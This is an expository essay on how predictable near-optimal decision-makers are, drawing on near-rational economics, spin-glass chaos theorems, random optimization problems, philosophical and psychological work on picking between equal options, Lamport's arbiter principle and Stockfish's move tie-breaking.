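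Near-optimality alone does not imply that prices will stay the same. A firm willing to lose 0.25% could also change its price every week within the range that this tolerance allows. Akerlof and Yellen's result also depends on a tie-breaking rule that firms keep the old price when changing it would gain them little.

John Cochrane (1989) applied this reasoning to household spending in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption to Near-Rational Alternatives*. Under the standard theory, people should spread their spending over time and not react when an expected change in income arrives. Tests on aggregate data often rejected the theory because spending followed current income too closely. Cochrane calculated that a typical consumer would lose less than a dollar per quarter by following the kinds of spending rule that could produce those rejections.

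For a consumer with logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, a small proportional error x in spending causes a loss worth about x²/2 of that spending. If she spends $3,000 a quarter on average but alternates between 1% too much and 1% too little, each error is $30 and the resulting loss is worth about 15 cents a quarter. An economist with enough data can detect the $30 swings even though the consumer may never notice the loss.

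### What a test of optimization can reject

Raj Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities with Optimization Frictions*, turned the tolerance into a range for the quantity that economists want to estimate. He studied labor supply, where the elasticity e is the percentage change in hours that a worker would ideally make when take-home pay per hour changes by 1%. Suppose that workers tolerate a loss of up to a share δ of their earnings, because adjusting is costly or they are not paying attention. Their hours can then differ from the ideal by a proportion of up to about

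√(2eδ)

With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tolerance of 1%, hours can differ from the optimum by up to 10% in either direction, so a worker whose ideal week is 40 hours could work anywhere from 36 to 44.

Such a worker may not respond to a tax change at all, because the same hours could be at the top of the old range and the bottom of the new one. If take-home pay changes by a proportion Δ and hours stay the same, the true elasticity can be anything from zero to 8δ/Δ². For a 10% change and a tolerance δ of 1%, the upper limit is 8, so observing no change in hours rules out almost nothing. For a 50% change, the limit is 0.32. Large changes in incentives are therefore much better tests than small ones.

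Chetty found that people in studies of working hours would typically have lost less than 1% of their earnings by ignoring the tax changes. Small frictions could therefore reconcile many estimates that had seemed to conflict. After allowing for these frictions, he estimated an elasticity of 0.33 for hours among people who work and 0.25 for the decision whether to work. Frictions matter less for the decision whether to work, because someone who stays in a job that has become clearly worse than not working loses in proportion to the difference, not to its square.

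Rejecting exact optimization therefore does not show whether people come close to it. In the auction, a risk-neutral bidder with value 0.6 who bids 0.48 is not optimizing exactly, but she is within a 3% tolerance. That tolerance still excludes most bids, because it allows only those between about 0.42 and 0.48. A 20% tolerance allows bids from about 0.36 to 0.52, and if the tester may widen it after seeing the bids, no bid can count against the theory. Stahl showed how freely chosen rewards can make almost any behavior nearly optimal. He concludes that economists can do without the optimization interpretation and should look for rules that predict new behavior better. His conclusion is weaker when an experimenter sets the payoffs and states the tolerance in advance, although even with cash prizes the experimenter does not know subjects' attitudes to risk or how much they enjoy winning.

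## Problems whose best score is predictable but whose best solution is not

An agent near the top of a single smooth peak is also fairly near the best action, but this may not be true when the agent makes many decisions that affect one another. In some large problems, two solutions can both score within 1% of the best and have no more in common than two series of coin tosses. Mathematicians have proved this for problems whose scores depend on random numbers, where they can work out what happens in nearly every large instance.

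### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

Suppose a host has to send each of N guests to one of two rooms. Every pair of guests has a number g_ij, which is positive if the two want to be together and negative if they want to be apart. The host sets σ_i = 1 if guest i goes to the first room and σ_i = −1 otherwise, and wants the highest possible total

S(σ) = Σ g_ij σ_i σ_j, summed over all pairs

The host usually can't please everyone. If Ann wants to be with Bob, Bob wants to be with Carol, and Carol wants to avoid Ann, at least one pair will be disappointed. When the g_ij are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the problem is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which the physicists David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced in 1975 to study magnetic materials called spin glasses.

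Swapping the two rooms changes no pair, so every solution is in an exact tie with its mirror image. To compare two solutions σ and σ′, researchers use the overlap

R = (1/N) Σ σ_i σ′_i

The overlap is 1 if the solutions are identical, −1 if every guest has changed rooms and 0 if half of them have. An overlap near 0 also means that one solution is useless for predicting which guests share a room in the other. If the overlap is R, the two solutions agree on about (1 + R²)/2 of the pairs, which is about half when R is near 0.

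### How little the best score varies

With 10,000 guests, the score of a random split has a standard deviation of about 7,070. The best split scores about 763,000, according to a formula that Giorgio Parisi found and Michel Talagrand later proved.

The best score varies little from one set of guests to another. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) starts from the known result that, when scores follow bell curves, the variance of the best score is never larger than the largest variance of any single solution's score. For 10,000 guests, the standard deviation of the best score is therefore at most 7,070, which is less than 1% of the best score. Someone who knows only the number of guests can predict an optimal host's total to within a percent or two.

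Chatterjee calls a problem superconcentrated if the variance of the best score, as a fraction of this upper limit, goes to zero as the problem grows. In *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009), he proved this for a smoothed version of the best score in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, showing that its variance is smaller than the limit by a factor that grows like log N. In *On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model* (2016), Chen, Handschy and Lerman proved it for the best score itself, but did not show how fast the fraction shrinks.

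### Why the best solution is unstable

Now change every preference slightly. Replace each g by

ρ g + √(1 − ρ²) g′

where g′ is a fresh, independent draw from the same bell curve. The new preferences have the same distribution as the old ones and a correlation of ρ with them. With ρ = 0.99, the added noise has about 14% of the standard deviation of the preferences. A problem is chaotic if its best solution becomes almost unrelated to the old one even as ρ approaches 1, provided that the problem grows large enough.

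Chatterjee proved that superconcentration and chaos are equivalent for problems whose scores jointly follow bell curves. His proof rests on an identity that connects the variance of the best score to the stability of the best solution. For a large Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem it amounts to

(variance of the best score) / (variance of one solution's score) ≈ average of R²

where R is the overlap between the old and new best solutions, and the average covers all values of ρ from 0 to 1 equally. If the same solution always won, R² would always be 1, and the best score would vary as much as that solution's own score. If different solutions win as the preferences change, the best score no longer depends on the luck of any one of them, so it varies less.

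The average of R² never falls as ρ rises, so if the overall average is close to zero, R² must be close to zero at every ρ except those very near 1. Chatterjee's bound is that the average of R² at ρ is at most the variance ratio divided by 1 − ρ. If the variance ratio is 0.001, then at ρ = 0.9 the average of R² is at most 0.01. An overlap of 0.1, for which R² is 0.01, means that the two solutions agree on 55% of the guests.

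Physicists had expected chaos in this model since the 1980s. Chatterjee gave the first proof in 2009, but only for solutions drawn at random with probabilities that rise with their scores. Chen and colleagues extended it to the exact best solution. They showed that, for any fixed ρ below 1, the probability of an overlap larger than any chosen amount shrinks exponentially with N. Their theorem also covers preferences about groups of four, six or any other even number of guests. Eldan's *A simple approach to chaos for p-spin models* (2020) proved chaos for mixtures that include odd-sized groups, using a slightly different measure of overlap.

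Chaos also occurs in a problem much like planning a route. A traveller starts at one corner of a grid, moves only north or east, and collects a random score at each of n junctions. Chatterjee proved that if all the scores change slightly, the fraction of junctions shared by the old and new best routes approaches zero as n grows.

### Many near-best solutions far apart

Chaos implies that the original problem has near-best solutions that differ greatly. Suppose the host solves the problem with slightly changed preferences, at ρ = 0.99, and then applies that solution to the real guests. Its expected score is exactly 99% of the expected best, because the real preferences equal 0.99 times the changed ones plus independent noise, and the noise averages to zero. But in a large problem, the solution has almost no overlap with the true best. Repeating the procedure with fresh noise gives another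 such solution that is nearly unrelated to the first.

Chatterjee used this argument to prove that the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has what he called multiple valleys in a weak sense. (Physicists look for the lowest energy instead of the highest score, so their valleys are peaks here.) With probability approaching 1 as N grows, there are at least (log N)^(1/8) solutions that are almost unrelated to each other and score within a fraction (log N)^(−1/8) of the best. These bounds are extremely weak at any realistic size. With 6 × 10²³ guests, they guarantee only two solutions, each scoring at least 39% of the best.

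Chen and colleagues improved the count by showing that the number of nearly unrelated solutions within any fixed tolerance, however small, grows exponentially with N. They left open how quickly the tolerance could shrink as N grows.

Having many possible solutions isn't enough to produce this. Chatterjee compares the model with one in which each guest has a preference g_i for one of the rooms, and the host maximizes Σ g_i σ_i. There are still 2^N ways to divide the guests, but the best one sends each guest to the preferred room, and any near-best solution must agree with it almost everywhere. Moving a guest out of the preferred room lowers the total by 2|g_i|, so the changes that lower it least involve guests with weak preferences. A solution whose total is within 1% of the best can differ from the best solution on at most about 8% of guests.

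In both models, if a predictor's estimates of the preferences have a correlation of 0.99 with the truth, the solution that is best by those estimates scores 99% of the true best on average. The predictor places 95.5% of guests correctly when they care only about rooms, but when they care about each other, its accuracy approaches 50% as N grows, even after choosing the more favourable labelling of the rooms. In the second case, the predicted solution would still be excellent to carry out, but it would be almost no help in predicting what an exact optimizer will do.

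### Gaps between near-best solutions

Near-best solutions can also form clusters. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, describes problems in which any two near-best solutions are either close together or far apart, with no distances in between. His main example is number partitioning, where the task is to split a list of random numbers into two groups with totals as nearly equal as possible.

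For example, suppose that any two near-best solutions differ on either less than 5% of their entries or more than 20%. If two of them each differ from a third on less than 5%, they differ from each other on less than 10%, and therefore on less than 5%. The near-best solutions therefore form separate clusters. A predictor who learns which cluster contains the agent's solution, perhaps by seeing some of its entries, can predict over 95% of its entries. Multiple valleys alone do not imply such clusters, since near-best solutions might also exist at every distance in between.

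The gap also limits which algorithms can find a near-best solution. An algorithm is input-stable if a small change in its input changes its output only slightly. If the numbers in its input list are replaced one at a time until the whole list is new, its output moves in small steps from its first solution to one for an unrelated list. If near-best solutions for unrelated lists are far apart, the output must pass through intermediate distances from the first solution. When the gap also holds between near-best solutions for different lists along the path, no near-best solution lies at those distances, so the algorithm must fail to find one for at least one list. *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property* (2023) studies where the property begins in spin-glass models and in random k-SAT, a problem about satisfying many logical conditions at once.

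An input-stable algorithm is easier to predict than an exact optimizer, because running it on good estimates of the input gives nearly the same output as running it on the true input. But the overlap gap can prevent such an algorithm from reliably finding near-optimal solutions. A predictor who assumes that an agent using the algorithm has found one would then be wrong about the agent's score as well.

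### Problems whose near-best solutions agree

Other random problems also have a predictable best score, but their best solution is nearly unique. In the random assignment problem, n jobs have to go to n machines, one each, and the cost of doing each job on each machine is an independent random number. In *The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem*, Aldous (2000) proved that if the costs are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean n, the average cost per job in the best assignment approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, as n grows.

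Aldous also proved a property he calls asymptotic essential uniqueness. If a method's assignments differ from the best ones on at least a fraction δ of the jobs, on average, then in the limit of large n they cost at least ε(δ) more per job, where ε(δ) > 0 does not depend on n. So if a large assignment's cost is close enough to optimal, it gives nearly every job the same machine as the best assignment.

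Aldous proved that in a large problem the best assignment gives a job its kth cheapest machine with probability 2^(−k). A predictor who knows only that job's costs can therefore guess the cheapest machine and be right half the time, even with thousands of machines to choose from.

How much near-best solutions can differ depends on how quickly the score worsens as the solution changes. In *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, Aldous and Percus define ε as the smallest loss in score needed to change a fraction δ of the best solution. They look for an exponent a such that, for small changes, ε is proportional to δ^a.

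The exponent is 2 for the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects a set of points. Adding a link to the tree creates a loop, and removing the longest other link in that loop gives a new tree. The number of such swaps that lengthen the tree by less than a small amount β is proportional to β, and each adds about β/2 on average. Making all of them therefore changes a fraction of the tree proportional to β and adds a total length proportional to β². *Near-Minimal Spanning Trees*, by Aldous, Bordenave and Lelarge, turns this reasoning into a proof for random points in two or more dimensions and for grids with random link lengths.

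For the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points, the exponent appears to be 3. Aldous and Percus found exact solutions to 100 random problems with 512 points in each of two, three and four dimensions. They then added a small penalty to every link in the best tour and solved each problem again to see which links changed. The fitted exponents ranged from 2.94 to 3.24. They also got 3 by combining analysis and simulation in a simplified model with independent random distances. These results do not prove that the exponent is 3. *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (Chatterjee and Ray, 2024) reports that even asymptotic essential uniqueness remains a conjecture for random points in the plane.

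A larger exponent allows near-best solutions to differ more from the best one. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the fraction of the solution that can change shrinks by a factor of about 32 when the exponent is 2 but only 10 when it is 3.

| Random problem | Near-best solutions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model | Exponentially many are nearly unrelated | Proof by Chen and colleagues |
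| Best route across a grid | Some share almost nothing with the best | A result that Aldous and Percus call elementary |
| Assignment of jobs to machines | All agree with the best on most jobs | Proof by Aldous |
| Minimum spanning tree | All agree with the best on most links, exponent 2 | Proof by Aldous and colleagues |
| Travelling salesman in the plane | All agree with the best on most links, exponent 3 | Conjecture, with simulations by Aldous and Percus |

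### Predicting with approximate knowledge

Suppose a predictor knows every cost in an assignment problem to within 1%. The assignment with the lowest estimated cost then costs at most 1.01/0.99 times the true minimum, or about 2% more. In Aldous and Percus's simulations of a closely related problem, matching points in pairs, a solution about 2% above the minimum could differ from the best in up to roughly a quarter of the pairs. By that measure, the predictor would get at least about three quarters of the assignment right, and better estimates would raise that share. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, by contrast, improving the correlation from 0.99 to 0.999 would not help if the problem were large enough.

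The effect of a predictor's errors also depends on how they are spread across the input. Chatterjee and Ray take n random points, move one of them from its original place to a new random one, and find the shortest tour. Repeating this for each point, with the others in their original places, gives n tours. They proved that most of these tours fall into groups of similar tours, and that the number of groups does not grow with n. They proved a similar kind of stability for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. These results are compatible with chaos, which comes from changing a much larger part of the input or from small errors in all of it. If a predictor overestimates every preference by the same 10%, the best solution does not change.

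Real tasks may be much more predictable than these random ones. The guests' preferences in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model are independent, and none stands out. Chen and colleagues showed that if all guests also slightly prefer the same room, the best solutions before and after a small change keep a positive overlap, although it stays below 1 however small the change. With this shared preference, the best score is no longer superconcentrated. In the Edwards–Anderson model, guests care only about a few neighbours, and Chatterjee proved that the old best solution still predicts better than chance which neighbours share a room. His 2009 paper left open whether each guest's room is chaotic.

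The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and most give no useful figure for a particular size. Chatterjee says his bound for routes across a grid has no practical significance even when the number of junctions is comparable to the number of atoms in a few grams of matter. Eldan's proof gives no rate. So a predictor can't use these results to determine whether a task with 200 decisions is chaotic. A predictor who can solve the task can check directly by adding errors of a realistic size to the estimates, solving it again several times, and counting how many decisions change.

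## How people decide between equal options

To predict which of several near-best options an agent will take, a predictor has to know how the agent chooses among them. When the agent is a person, the predictor can't learn this by reading source code. People choose every day between options they have no reason to rank, though philosophers have argued for centuries about whether such a choice is possible. Psychologists have found that some of these arbitrary choices are easier to predict than one might expect.

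### Buridan's ass

In the story of Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher who held that the will cannot break a tie between two courses it judges equal. Later writers used the story to mock that view.

The Persian theologian al-Ghazali discussed the problem in the eleventh century, before Buridan. To show that God could have created the world at one moment rather than another even if all moments were alike, he imagined a hungry man who can take only one of two equally tempting dates. Since the man will obviously take one, al-Ghazali concluded that choice must involve "a quality the nature of which is to differentiate between two similar things". *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) quotes this passage from the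 philosopher Nicholas Rescher's history of the problem. Averroes replied in the twelfth century that the man prefers eating to going hungry but has no preference between the dates, so either will do.

Several later philosophers resisted the idea of a decision without a preference. As Champagne recounts, Descartes thought indifference was the lowest grade of freedom and a sign of missing knowledge, and Spinoza doubted that someone unable to choose between two equal options would still count as a person. Leibniz held that everything has a sufficient reason, so perceptions too small to notice must always incline the will toward one option. In "Choice Without Preference" (1959–60), Rescher argued that a person whose reasons are perfectly balanced should select at random.

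If Leibniz is right, someone who knew all of a person's reasons, including those the person hadn't noticed, could always predict what the person would do. On al-Ghazali's view, even that knowledge may not be enough to predict the action.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser supplied the modern terms in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). People choose when they take an option because they have a reason to prefer it, and pick when they take one of several options without such a reason. According to *Future intentions, plans, and the problem of Buridan's Ass*, an agent faces a Buridan case when they can have only one of two options, prefer neither to the other, and would rather have either than nothing.

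A standard example is a supermarket shopper who wants one can of soup and finds rows of the same soup at the same price. She has a good reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one, so she just picks one. If she took none because she couldn't justify one can over another, she would be ignoring her reason to take a can.

Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one’s mind*, distinguishes three situations in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser consider picking rational. Each causes a different difficulty for a predictor:

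- **The options are alike.** With identical cans of pickles, nothing about their value favours any one of them.
- **The options differ, but the agent cannot tell how.** A treasure lies behind one of two identical doors. A predictor who knows where it is still has no better idea of which door the agent will open.
- **Comparing the options isn't worth the effort.** A traveller books an acceptable hotel without studying the alternatives. A predictor who works out which hotel suits her best may name the wrong one, because she never made the comparison.

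Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also answer a sceptic who denies that people ever pick. The sceptic can argue, as Leibniz did, that no two things are exactly alike, so a preference can always rest on some difference. Picking does not require identical objects, however. Pettigrew, in a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, *Normal Rationality*, explains that people often do not know how the options differ, or know of differences that do not affect their value. For example, a can may weigh a fraction of a gram more than the next, but a shopper who does not know this cannot choose it for that reason. Champagne points out that if an experimenter told her the weights, this would change the decision that needed explaining. Even then, she might not care about differences beyond the second decimal place.

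A harder objection is that something she didn't notice may have moved her hand. The social theorist Jon Elster suggested that a value-neutral feature, such as how easily an option catches the eye, could lead someone to pick it. Champagne thinks that adding such a cause turns picking back into choosing, and he would rather accept that people have a separate power to pick. However, a cause need not be a reason. If sunlight on one can draws the shopper's hand, she has not counted the sunlight in that can's favour. Peter Stone similarly argues in *The Concept of Picking* that when reasons leave several options open, the agent falls back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. He distinguishes this from following a hunch, giving in to a brute desire or holding a formal lottery. On his account, a pick can be fully predictable to someone who knows the process.

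Picking is also a problem for theories that say people can intentionally do only what seems best to them. In "A Solution for Buridan's Ass" (2016), Eugene Chislenko defends such theories by arguing that people can decide to act non-intentionally. On his account, the shopper intentionally takes a can of soup, but she does not intentionally take this can rather than the one next to it. As in Averroes's reply, her preference explains why she takes a can but need not explain which one.

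It is reasonable to just pick one of two equally good cans, but someone with equally strong evidence for two conflicting claims should not just pick one to believe. *The Beliefs and Intentions of Buridan's Ass* (2017) attributes this contrast to the difference between rational intentions and rational actions, and denies that it reveals a deep division between practical and theoretical reason.

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggested that people may pick not only groceries but even the commitments that make them who they are. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit later argued that standard decision theory suits medium-sized decisions and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment. When a decision will change someone's values, it is unclear whether the old or the new values should guide it. She also argued that reasons always come from within some framework, so people cannot use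 reasons to justify their most basic framework. Ben-Menahem replies that beliefs do not form a deductive system with fixed axioms. People often abandon an ideology because they dislike where it has led, which is a reason they can recognize from within it.

### Rules for picking

A shopper who faces identical cans every week can avoid repeated indecision by adopting a rule, such as always taking the can on the left. Pettigrew calls adopting such a rule a second-order decision, meaning a decision about how to decide. The shopper has a reason to adopt some rule, because it saves effort, even if she has no reason to favour the left over the right.

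A shopper who settles ties by taking the left-hand can is completely predictable even though she is indifferent between the cans. Pettigrew notes that this undermines the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. An economist who saw her take the left-hand can 50 times might conclude that she preferred it. Swapping the cans would show that she was choosing by position, not by some quality of the can. Cutting the price of the right-hand can by a few cents would then test whether she cared about position, since a shopper who uses position only to settle ties should switch if she notices the discount.

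Groups adopt similar rules. Drivers in Britain keep to the left, which is as good as keeping to the right as long as everyone does the same. Courts acquit when the evidence on guilt is balanced, but Pettigrew points out that this rule has a substantive reason, since society would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. A predictor who knows the reason for a rule may be able to infer the rule, but knowing about soup doesn't help predict whether a shopper goes left or right.

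Tossing a coin is also a rule for deciding, but someone still has to pick which option goes with heads. If the coin is fair, that assignment does not affect either option's probability of being selected.

### The small-improvement test

A small incentive can break an exact tie but may not settle other decisions that look like ties. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, describes a donor who has settled on a charity and can pay by Visa or Mastercard. If the two cards are otherwise exactly equal and Visa offers to add 0.5% to the donation, it would be mad not to use Visa. But someone who owes money to an acquaintance, and could instead use it to meet an urgent need in her home village, may be just as torn after being offered a 0.5% bonus on the money she sends to the village.

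The test starts with two options, A and B, neither of which seems better, and adds a third, A+, which is A with a small improvement. If A and B were exactly equal, A+ would have to be better than B, because it is better than A. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equal.

Philosophers disagree about what the relation is instead. Ruth Chang calls it parity, a fourth way in which options can compare besides one being better, the other being better, or both being equal. Others hold that the options are incomparable. Williams, following John Broome, argues that it is indeterminate which option is better. In his simplified model, an option that scores x by one value and y by another has the overall value

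wx + (1 − w)y

where w is the weight on the first value. There is no fact about exactly what w should be, but some range of weights is acceptable.

For example, suppose someone can give a box of goods to an arts charity or to a charity for the homeless. The arts donation scores 10 for art and 0 for relieving homelessness, and the other donation scores the reverse. Let w be the weight on art and 1 − w the weight on relieving homelessness, and suppose any w from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable. As w rises across that range, the value of the arts donation rises from 4 to 6 and the value of the other falls from 6 to 4. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to the arts donation makes it better only if w is above 0.475, so neither donation is better at every acceptable weight. The bonus has to exceed 2 before the arts donation is always better. If w were fixed at 0.5, any bonus above zero would be enough.

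A predictor who can offer incentives can almost eliminate some ties. A discount of a few cents on one can of soup should make most shoppers who notice it take that can, although people often ignore gains that small. When options are hard to compare, the predictor may need a large incentive and may not know in advance how large.

The predictor can also get evidence about the kind of decision by offering a small bonus on A one day and the same bonus on B the next. Someone who compares the two carefully and is close to indifferent should take the improved option both times. Someone who takes A both times may prefer A by more than the bonus. Parity is harder to detect, because a person who may reasonably take either option might happen to take the improved one. Someone who doesn't know which option is better can behave the same way, so the predictor needs other evidence to tell parity, Chang's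 explanation, from ignorance.

Hard comparisons also differ from ties in a way that helps the predictor. According to Chang, as Williams reports, a person who resolves a conflict one way is committed to resolving similar conflicts the same way. In the charity example, giving to the arts without any bonus commits the donor to a weight of at least 0.5, so the donor should give to the arts again next time. Chang supports this with the example of someone who turns down A+ for B and later exchanges B for A. Each step seems permissible, but the person ends up with A when they could have had A+. Picking a can of soup creates no such commitment, so yesterday's choice helps to predict today's only if the shopper has a rule or a habit.

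*Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) also describes hard cases as those in which the agent has reasons for every option, but weighing them does not settle which to choose. In these cases, knowing the agent's reasons is not enough to predict the action, even though the options are not equal.

### Decisions near a deadline

Picking breaks the tie, but it takes time. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision, such as left or right, within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values, such as a position.

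The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A_t(x) is the position at time t of an ass that starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that A_t(x) depends continuously on x, so an arbitrarily small change in the starting position cannot make the later position jump. As x goes from 0 to 1, A_t(x) must therefore pass through every value in between, so for some range of starting positions the ass is at neither bale at time t. The argument works for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

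A simple model shows how small that range can be. Suppose the ass walks away from the midpoint at a speed proportional to its distance from it, so that the distance grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, every second. The share of starting positions from which it has not reached a bale after t seconds is

e^(−t)

The share still undecided is about one in 22,000 after 10 seconds and one in 485 million after 20. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Lamport says the probability of indecision also falls exponentially in well-designed circuits.

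Adding a rule such as "if undecided, go left" does not solve the problem, because the ass then has to decide whether it is undecided. Random vibrations do not solve it either, because they may push the ass away from the point of balance but are just as likely to push it there from somewhere else. They stop anyone from starving the ass deliberately, but it could still starve by accident. Lamport believed that the principle also holds under quantum mechanics, but he based this on an analysis of one device and had no general proof.

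Lamport gives the practical example of a driver who must either cross a railway line or wait for the train to pass. Drivers who arrive early enough cross safely, and those who arrive late enough wait. By continuity, some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes. A driver who must pass a tree on the left or the right can avoid hitting it by stopping first, but there is no limit on how long he may stay stopped.

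Computer engineers encountered the problem in arbiters, circuits that decide, for instance, whether a signal arrived before or after a certain moment. Either answer is usually acceptable, but a circuit that has not settled on one can output an intermediate voltage that some parts of the computer read as 0 and others as 1. Allowing a little extra time makes such failures extremely rare. A program that compares two stored numbers normally avoids the problem because the voltages are already in separate ranges for 0 and 1, so it can apply the rule "if equal, take the first" without delay.

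The conclusion depends on the continuity assumption. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* notes that continuity must be proved for the device in question, and that some reasonable models combining discrete and continuous variables do allow reliable arbiters. Lamport reports that a carefully designed test can keep an arbiter that normally decides within a microsecond undecided for milliseconds. Experiments can show long delays like this, but they cannot establish that the decision time is unbounded, since an arbiter that is undecided after a week might always decide within a year.

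People seem to show the same effect. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport describes a psychologist who timed subjects choosing between two alternatives. The psychologist's formula fitted the data perfectly and gave a decision time that grew without limit as the alternatives approached equality, but the curve drawn through the data levelled off. A forecast of which of two options someone will have chosen by a deadline should therefore include some probability that they will have chosen neither, especially when the options are nearly equal and the deadline is short. Lamport did not know how large that probability is at real railway crossings.

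### Patterns in arbitrary picks

When people do decide in time, their picks are often very uneven. In the best-known example, reported in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 shoppers which pair was of the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the votes. Someone who always guessed the rightmost pair would have been correct 40% of the time, instead of the 25% expected from even picks. With so few shoppers, the true share for that pair could plausibly be anywhere from under 30% to over 50%.

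No shopper mentioned position as a reason for the decision, and nearly all denied its influence when Nisbett and Wilson asked about it directly. So people may not know the tie-breaking rule they follow, and they may give a reason for a pick they made without one. The study does not quite show how people behave when they know the options are equal, because the question implied that one pair was better and the shoppers may have thought they had found it.

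Nicholas Christenfeld studied more ordinary cases in "Choices from Identical Options" (1995) and found a different pattern. People taking a product from a supermarket shelf, using a public restroom or marking one of several identical symbols tended to avoid the ends. In a restroom with four stalls, the middle two accounted for about 60% of the toilet paper used, compared with the 50% expected from even use. Knowing this would help a predictor only modestly, since a guess about the particular stall would still be wrong roughly 70% of the time. People choosing between equally good routes on a map tended to put off turning for as long as possible.

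The position people favour depends on the setting, according to Maya Bar-Hillel's 2015 review. People tend to choose middle positions on supermarket shelves and in multiple-choice tests, but restaurant dishes sell better at the beginning or end of a list, and candidates benefit from being first on a ballot. Bar-Hillel explains these differences by applying a few familiar psychological principles to each setting. In earlier work with Yigal Attali, she found that people guessing the answer to a single four-option question favoured the middle positions over the outer ones by as much as three or four to one. At three to one, the two middle positions get 75% of guesses, so predicting one of them would be right about 37.5% of the time if they were equally popular.

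These group patterns do not show how consistently any one person picks. If 40% of shoppers take the right-hand item, each shopper might take it on 40% of visits, or the same 40% of shoppers might take it every time. Someone who can watch one shopper repeatedly would find that shopper's choices much easier to predict in the second case. Many of the situations in Bar-Hillel's review also involve options that differ. In those situations, people may choose the item in a certain position more often because the position draws their attention to it and they then have a reason to choose it.

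Brain recordings offer some evidence that picking and choosing work differently. "Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter" (Maoz et al., 2019) analysed data from 18 people who pressed one of two keys to select between charities. In the deliberate trials, the selection determined which charity could receive a $1,000 donation. In the arbitrary trials, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. Participants' earlier ratings of the charities predicted their deliberate decisions much better than their arbitrary ones.

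The researchers looked for the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain that earlier experiments had found before spontaneous movements. It appeared before arbitrary decisions but was absent, or too weak to detect, before deliberate ones. They propose that random fluctuations in the brain accumulate until they trigger an arbitrary decision, while the values of the options drive a deliberate one. The sample was small, and the recordings do not prove this explanation. Researchers also find the readiness potential by averaging many trials, and it indicates that a movement is coming, not which charity the person will pick.

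## How chess engines choose among equally evaluated moves

Chess engines also have to choose between moves they score equally. Their tie-breaking rules are in their source code, so a predictor can often read them. Ties are common because engines score moves in fixed steps. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, explain that engines give values in hundredths of a pawn and mostly use no finer units internally. For a time, Stockfish rounded its scores during the search to steps of about 0.04 pawns.

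### The search from the current position

Stockfish and most other traditional engines use alpha-beta search with iterative deepening. The engine searches one ply ahead, then two, then three, until its time runs out. Each round starts with the move that did best in the previous round. The engine calculates a score for that move, then uses a narrow-window search to test only whether each later move beats the best score so far. This test takes much less work because one good reply by the opponent can be enough to rule the move out.

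For example, suppose White has two moves, A and B, and the engine searches A first and scores it at 30 hundredths of a pawn. Black has three replies to B, which lead to scores of 30, 45 and 60 for White. Black would choose the first, so B is also worth 30. The engine searches that reply first, establishes that B cannot be worth more than 30, and drops B without searching the other two. If the second reply had led to −200, B would have been a terrible move, but the engine would have stopped at the same point. It therefore plays A without determining whether B was equally good or much worse. With the original scores, if the engine had searched B first, it would have dropped A for the same reason and played B.

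In *Ordering of Root moves and search instability !*, a thread on a programmers' forum, MahmoudUthman asked whether it was normal that reordering the first moves changed his engine's results. Pawel Koziol, another engine author, replied with an example from the opening position. Suppose the engine calculates that the best play after either 1.e4 or 1.d4 is 1...e6, followed by White advancing the other central pawn. Both lines reach the same position, so the first moves have the same value, and the engine plays whichever it searched first. A third programmer added that in a plain search without shortcuts, reordering may change the move but must never change the score.

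The small engine in the Chess Programming Wiki's *CPW-Engine root* applies the rule with one comparison, replacing its best move only when the new score is strictly greater than the old one. An engine with narrow-window searches can't safely accept equal scores. In the example, the search shows only that B is worth at most 30, so an engine that accepted B as an equal could play it even though it is worth −200.

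The order in which an engine first considers its moves can depend on details that nobody meant as a preference. vipermate-journal's *The surprising effects of the "default" move ordering* (2023) describes an engine that took its legal moves from a software library, which listed king moves first, then pawn moves, and queen moves last. The developer switched to a stable sort, which kept moves of equal priority in that order, and the engine then had to evaluate about 24% fewer positions. An arbitrary order can therefore affect both an engine's speed and its choice of move.

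### Stockfish's rule

In the source code of Stockfish (2025), a later move replaces the best move so far only if its score is strictly higher. Every move that fails this test, including one that ties the best score, gets a score of minus infinity. The program then sorts the moves by score, breaking ties by each move's score at the previous depth. The sort is stable, so the new best move goes to the front and the rest keep their order. A comment in the code calls this stability critical.

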